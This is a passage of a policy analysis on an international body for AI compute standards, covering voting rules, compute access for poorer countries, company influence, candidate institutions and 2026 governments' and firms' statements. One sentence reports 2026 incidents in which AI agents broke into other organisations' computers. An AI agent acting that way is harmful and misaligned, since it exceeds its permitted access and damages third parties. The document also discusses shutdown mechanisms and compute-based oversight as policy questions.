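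The default when no side can win a vote may matter more than the votes themselves. Under the ICAO-style procedure suggested earlier for small changes, a cut to a third of the present threshold would take effect unless a majority objected, so the United States would need ten allies to stop it. The United States would probably accept such a rule only for notification, which places little burden on developers, and demand a veto over anything that could delay a training run.

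### What countries without clusters would gain

*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a useful way to group countries by how much AI compute they have. Countries in the "Compute North" have enough AI chips to develop models, those in the "Compute South" can mostly only run them, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no significant AI compute. A country in the South might want time on a large cluster abroad, while one in the Desert may first need reliable electricity and people who can use the chips.

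Access to compute would be the most tangible benefit. Camelli and de Mooij propose regional centres, shared access to compute and datasets in more languages, with money from a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. They give no amounts, but it is possible to work out what a small contribution would provide. If owners set aside 0.1% of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents, that would be 20,000 chips, or about 133 for each of 150 countries. On the assumptions used earlier, one country's chips could perform

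133 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in a year. That is about a twelfth of what it took to train GPT-4, which is plenty for adapting existing models to local languages or running them in hospitals. At $30,000 a chip, the pool would cost $600 million before electricity and buildings. It would be more useful to let countries apply for time than to divide the chips equally, because many could not use their share at first.

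The body could also provide expertise to governments, many of which have nobody who can tell whether a data centre contract is a good deal. Richardson and colleagues found that 537 of their 775 projects involved a foreign government or company, and they warn that a country may not control a data centre on its soil if a foreign company runs it. A government could learn from a registry who operates the clusters on its territory and which other governments can claim authority over them. This would cost very little, since the registry would collect the information anyway.

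Of the possible gains from membership, a say in how compute is distributed is the least certain, because the Consortium would only measure the distribution. But under a double majority, the 18 small members in the example could block tighter safety standards until the richer members paid into a fund. That would give the small members bargaining power, though using it could also delay a standard that protects them. The parties to the Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by agreeing on the funding and the limits together.

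### What part should companies play?

A body that sets compute standards could not work without companies. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, and universities produced one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest models, so outside experts know less about frontier training than they used to.

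Chip makers, cloud companies and AI laboratories each hold different information the body would need. Their interests also differ, so they are somewhat less likely to all push in the same direction. A laboratory that rents its chips might welcome a rule that makes cloud companies improve their security, while a chip maker is likely to oppose any limit on how much compute a customer may buy.

But the largest companies belong to more than one of these groups. Google designs its own chips, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, rents some of it to competitors such as Anthropic, and trains frontier models. If each group had its own representatives, Google could hold seats in all three. The body should therefore limit each company to one seat per committee.

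Carnegie expects that some AI institutions will admit companies and civil society groups as formal members alongside governments. Camelli and de Mooij also want companies to take part, but warn that small states could end up negotiating with firms whose technical knowledge gives them political influence. Companies should not vote on standards that regulate them, because a few of them could set a threshold just above their own next model or demand paperwork that only a large company can afford.

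Companies can also capture a body without voting, if its staff and delegates rely on them for every technical fact. The 2024 paper describes this risk in the ISO/IEC committee, where delegates without deep knowledge of AI consult their national industries. It suggests that government safety institutes should become the delegates' main advisers. This would help countries that have such an institute, but most countries don't have one. The compute body could employ a few engineers whom any member could consult, and bar them from working for a regulated company for a year or two after they leave. It would have to pay them well, since their most likely next employers would be the companies they had been checking.

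## Is a new institution needed, and would governments accept one?

Several existing organisations could do parts of an international compute body's work, and a new institution would take time to set up. The IAEA's Statute came into force about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter kept growing at its recent rate, multiplying by 2.5 each year, it would be about 25 times as large after the same delay (2.5^3.5 ≈ 25).

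### One institution or many

Brookings proposes connecting the existing efforts into a network, which would require no ratification and could survive the loss of one part. When President Trump ended the American reporting scheme in January 2025, the EU's compute threshold stayed in force. A single global scheme that depended on the United States might have collapsed.

A network works less well for a register. Suppose an American company owns 120,000 chips in Malaysia and reports them to a G7 register, while Malaysia reports them to a regional one. Anyone who adds up the two registers will count the chips twice. If instead the staff of each register assume the other has recorded the chips, nobody will count them. The registers would need to identify clusters in the same way and exchange their data, so even a network needs a small central office.

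Carnegie expects several overlapping institutions whether or not anybody plans them, because governments will take each issue to the forum that suits them best. If so, arguing for a single institution is partly a waste of time. Supporters of compute standards would do better to write a reporting form and a counting method that rival institutions could all use.

Microsoft's collection on global governance starts with the functions an institution should perform, then looks for a model. This order is useful because people who ask for "an IAEA for AI" have often chosen a model before deciding what needs to be inspected. Microsoft has reason to welcome a long discussion of functions, since a new institution would regulate it, but the method is sound. Applied to compute, it suggests that different organisations could collect the data, set the standards and check compliance.

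Accascina objects that none of the existing organisations can look inside the places where companies build frontier AI. By his account, all the UN's substantial work is on the demand side, meaning how people receive and use AI. A few governments make the decisions that affect everyone on the supply side, meaning how companies produce, test and release it. The White House decided on both the June directive that took Anthropic's most capable model offline worldwide and the US Commerce Department's clearance of the model, about two weeks later, for roughly a hundred American institutions.

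He proposes that the UN assemble a small evaluation unit from resources it already has, such as its International Computing Centre. The UN would then ask the laboratories for the access they voluntarily give the British and American testing institutes, so that the other 191 member states could share in the results. But the unit would mainly test finished models, not count chips, and companies could refuse to take part. A company worried about theft might reasonably hesitate to show an unreleased model to an organisation with 193 members.

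Accascina accepts that neither the United States nor China seems keen to open its laboratories, but argues that nuclear cooperation looked just as unlikely in 1953. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree to found the IAEA, but they never had to accept its inspections. The precedent shows that rivals can found an agency together, but it is little evidence that they would let its staff into their laboratories.

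The case for a new institution is strongest for verification, because no international organisation now does this for AI.

### Which existing bodies could take on compute?

The table lists the main candidates.

| Body | What it could do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Publish each country's total capacity | China as a member; power over companies |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | Standardise how developers count operations | Speed; any role in enforcement |
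| ITU | Write technical standards, for example for chip identities | Support from several large American companies; any role in enforcement |
| National AI safety institutes | Recommend a threshold | Counterparts in most countries; authority over foreign developers |
| UN scientific panel | Assess the evidence on compute | A right to companies' data; permission to cover military AI |
| IAEA | Advise on inspections and confidentiality | A mandate for AI; inspectors who know computing |

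The OECD is the most natural body to run a first register. Its AI compute project already counts cloud regions, it runs the reporting framework of the Hiroshima Process, and its members include the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Since the United States alone hosts about 72% of AI compute, an OECD register could cover most of the world's total without a new treaty. It would leave out China, Taiwan, Singapore and the Gulf states. The OECD can adopt decisions that bind its members, but any member can block a decision by voting against it, so the United States could stop a reporting duty there as easily as in a new body.

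The ITU has moved into AI quickly. According to Biometric Update, the study group that writes its security standards went from eight work items on AI agents to 25 within a year. In July 2026 the ITU also started a group on digital identity for people and agents, backed by 54 governments. The work on agents includes records that an auditor can check, and the same engineers could probably write a standard for chip identities. Poorer countries also play a large part in the study group. At its June meeting, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that the World Bank serves.

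A technical standard describes how to do something, but governments still have to decide who must follow it, who inspects and what penalties apply. The World Bank has advised governments not to wait for the standards to mature before acting.

Governments could start by combining the work of these bodies. The OECD would publish capacity totals from national reports, the ISO/IEC committee would define how to count operations, and the safety institutes would propose a threshold. This would require few new staff and no new building. Its main weakness is that China takes part only in the ISO/IEC work, so the arrangement would produce good figures only for countries that already trust one another.

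### Support for what, exactly?

Public support for an international AI institution grew quickly in 2026, but its supporters do not necessarily want compute standards. The table shows what the main statements are about.

| Statement | What its supporters want | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | An organisation that could help to slow frontier development | Pace of development |
| Staff of AI companies, July 2026 | Tools for pacing development | Pace of development |
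| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Testing, common standards and possibly a new institution | Models and capabilities; no mention of compute |
| Singapore, September 2026 | A UN framework convention on AI safeguards | Testing methods and incidents |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | A common framework for evaluation | Models and their risks |
| Co-chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, summary of the July 2026 meeting | More capacity in poorer countries | Compute as something to invest in |
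| AI Opportunity Partnership | Cooperation among trusted partners | Compute as part of the supply chain |

The last statement, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, deals most directly with hardware. It lists compute alongside minerals, energy and chipmaking as AI's "physical backbone", which the signatories want to build with partners they trust. A government with this aim might welcome a register of where chips are, but it has no obvious reason to want limits on how people use them.

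### The companies

In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". A week earlier, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, Anthropic had written that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing", if anyone could do it. Anthropic pointed to signs that AI systems were beginning to train their own successors, and OpenAI expected AI systems to do much of its research.

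In July, staff from rival AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). The head of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, found the agreement striking given the industry's many bitter rivalries.

An organisation trying to slow AI development would need something to control, and compute is a likely candidate. But Gizmodo's account does not mention compute, and OpenAI could equally mean an agreement to pause whenever a model fails a test. Both companies also expected to sell shares to the public in 2026. A company that answers to shareholders can slow down more easily if its competitors have to do the same, so both had a commercial reason to want rules for everyone.

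OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a requirement to register clusters would fall mainly on their cloud providers. The two companies' support for a watchdog is therefore weak evidence of how Amazon, Google or Oracle would react to a compute registry.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for an international body to oversee AI development. Støre said he was responding to the concerns of people at AI companies. He compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

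The text, which Stubb's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is less than a page long. The leaders ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before a model is released and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene ...".

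Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the world leaders' statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Complying with its request to explore something requires little action. Its phrase "enable verification" could mean anything from writing a manual for national regulators to creating an inspectorate.

The leaders never mention compute or chips. An institution that relied on their "capability thresholds" alone would call its members together only after a company had built a dangerous model. It would also need common danger levels. At present OpenAI, for example, decides for itself when a model reaches its "High" or "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

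Compute notices could fill part of this gap by showing the institution which models to test and when. That would be a sensible addition to the Call, but some signatories might not support it.

*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries on the launch list, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The other countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission, so either another country had joined or someone had counted Finland twice.

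The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign at the launch. France did not sign either, as the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* confirms. The organisers left the list open for other leaders to join.

Without the United States and China, the signatories host less than 18% of the world's AI compute, and Britain, France, Japan and India account for some of that. Even a third of that 18% would equal about 1.2 million H100s, nearly 40 times what a developer needs for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The signatories could require every operator on their territory to report its clusters, including the American companies that run many of them. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, would also give the group some influence over chip makers. The signatories could therefore start a useful register on their own, although it would miss most of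 the runs that produce frontier models.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders, so the safeguards need international cooperation. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, the leaders do not directly ask for a slowdown. Støre went a little further in the Finnish press release, saying that frontier development must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control of it.

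AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the approach is too slow. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told a news agency (*Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, cash.ch) that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions.

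Spielkamp is right that governments can use an international negotiation as an excuse to do nothing at home. Existing law would also be enough to deal with several of the 2026 incidents, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. It would be less useful to a country whose laws the developer can ignore. Kenya, whose president was among the signatories, cannot easily jail an executive in San Francisco.

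### A convention and another declaration

Five days after the launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Biometric Update reports that he pointed to the ITU for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification. Separating the two jobs makes sense, because engineers who write good standards are not necessarily good at catching people who break them.

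Balakrishnan acknowledged that countries do not trust one another, and would begin with comparable testing methods and cross-border reports of incidents. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration in favour of negotiations. The convention would still need rules on whether one country accepts another's evaluations, and on whether an international body could enforce anything itself. Balakrishnan's starting points concern models and incidents, but compute could be added later in a separate protocol, as it might under the framework convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed.

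France produced its own declaration on 9 November. The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cite the September Call, and their first promise is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Their three areas of consensus are predictable regulation, quick results on matters such as incident reporting and verification, and rigorous evaluation standards.

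Six countries signed the Paris declaration, and all of them except France had already signed the September Call. Ten companies also signed the declaration, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Microsoft signed.

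The companies promised to build ways of shutting down their models. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks a means of enforcement, and it contains no shared limits on risk. The companies would also control the shutdown mechanisms themselves, whereas under the Pause Button proposal a regulator could stop a cluster by declining to renew its chips' licences.

### The United States and China

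At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations. CNews, a Russian technology site, reports that President Trump also told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead. A few days earlier he had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

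November's remote-access rule shows that the US government is willing to regulate compute with a threshold when it writes the rule and grants the exceptions itself. The government objects to sharing that authority, which an international compute body would require it to do.

The Consortium's supporters could argue that it would help American export controls, because member governments would report chip transfers to non-members, and US officials want that information. This argument might persuade Washington to accept a registry, but it would also confirm China's suspicion that the registry exists to keep chips out of China.

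China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety. He said the opposite position would serve certain major powers that want to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". In July 2025 China had also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters.

It is hard to tell how much this support for cooperation means in practice. China did not sign the September Call at its launch or the Paris declaration. A government can easily favour cooperation until it is asked to let others count its chips, and China has a particular reason to refuse. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, China has smuggled chips equivalent to several hundred thousand H100s, and an honest declaration would show the United States how far its export controls have failed.

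The US and Chinese governments have been more willing to talk to each other. The Jakarta Post reports that their economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, days before Trump met President Xi. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after the summit the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November.

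Officials would use an incident channel after something has gone wrong, whereas a compute notice is meant to arrive before training starts. But if each government used the channel to send a few honest reports about its own incidents, the other would have some reason to believe its notices about large training runs. The same secure connection could carry those notices too, though this would require a further agreement between the two governments and would bypass any institution in which other countries have a vote.

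### The next meetings

AI has become a major subject at the UN. In the General Assembly's debate of September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised it, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations mentioned AI than climate change.

Governments disagree on how to address unequal access to AI. In November a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and sent it to the full Assembly for December. According to CNews, the resolution's sponsors want to give developing countries more access to AI technology and prevent a few companies and states from monopolising it. Western governments voted against it. Some may have objected to the sponsors, which included North Korea and Belarus, as much as to the text, so the vote is an imperfect measure of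 support for the resolution's aims. But a compute body that tried to measure fair distribution would probably reopen the same dispute.

Computing power came up at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva in July. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary names it among the gaps that decide which countries can develop AI. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* also reports calls for more investment in computing power. Governments that want to close this gap would need a reliable way to measure it, so they might support a registry. They have shown less interest in rules for the clusters they hope to build.

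On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also wants the framework to leave room for different national approaches. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-supported network for building AI skills has 27 centres in five regions, and that he has proposed a fund to go with it. Those centres could train the regulators that poorer countries would need to join a compute registry.

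Guterres steps down at the end of 2026, so most of the year before the deadline will fall under his successor. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, argue that continuing his AI initiatives will be a key task for the next Secretary-General. A successor with other priorities could let the deadline pass.

The General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026 to build support for the next Global Dialogue. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists that Dialogue for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* describes a forum that complements existing initiatives without centralising them and excludes military AI. The Dialogue cannot negotiate treaties, so a supporter of compute standards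 could hope for a favourable sentence in the next summary, but any binding text would have to come from elsewhere.

The G20 may offer a better opening. Britain will hold its presidency in 2027, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), his government hopes to advance international standards and draw on the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The United States and China are both members, and either could block a requirement to report clusters. Allies may also resist uniform rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models. Governments are more likely to accept a common method for counting the operations in a training run than a reporting requirement, because the method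 would restrict nobody and each government could still choose its own threshold.
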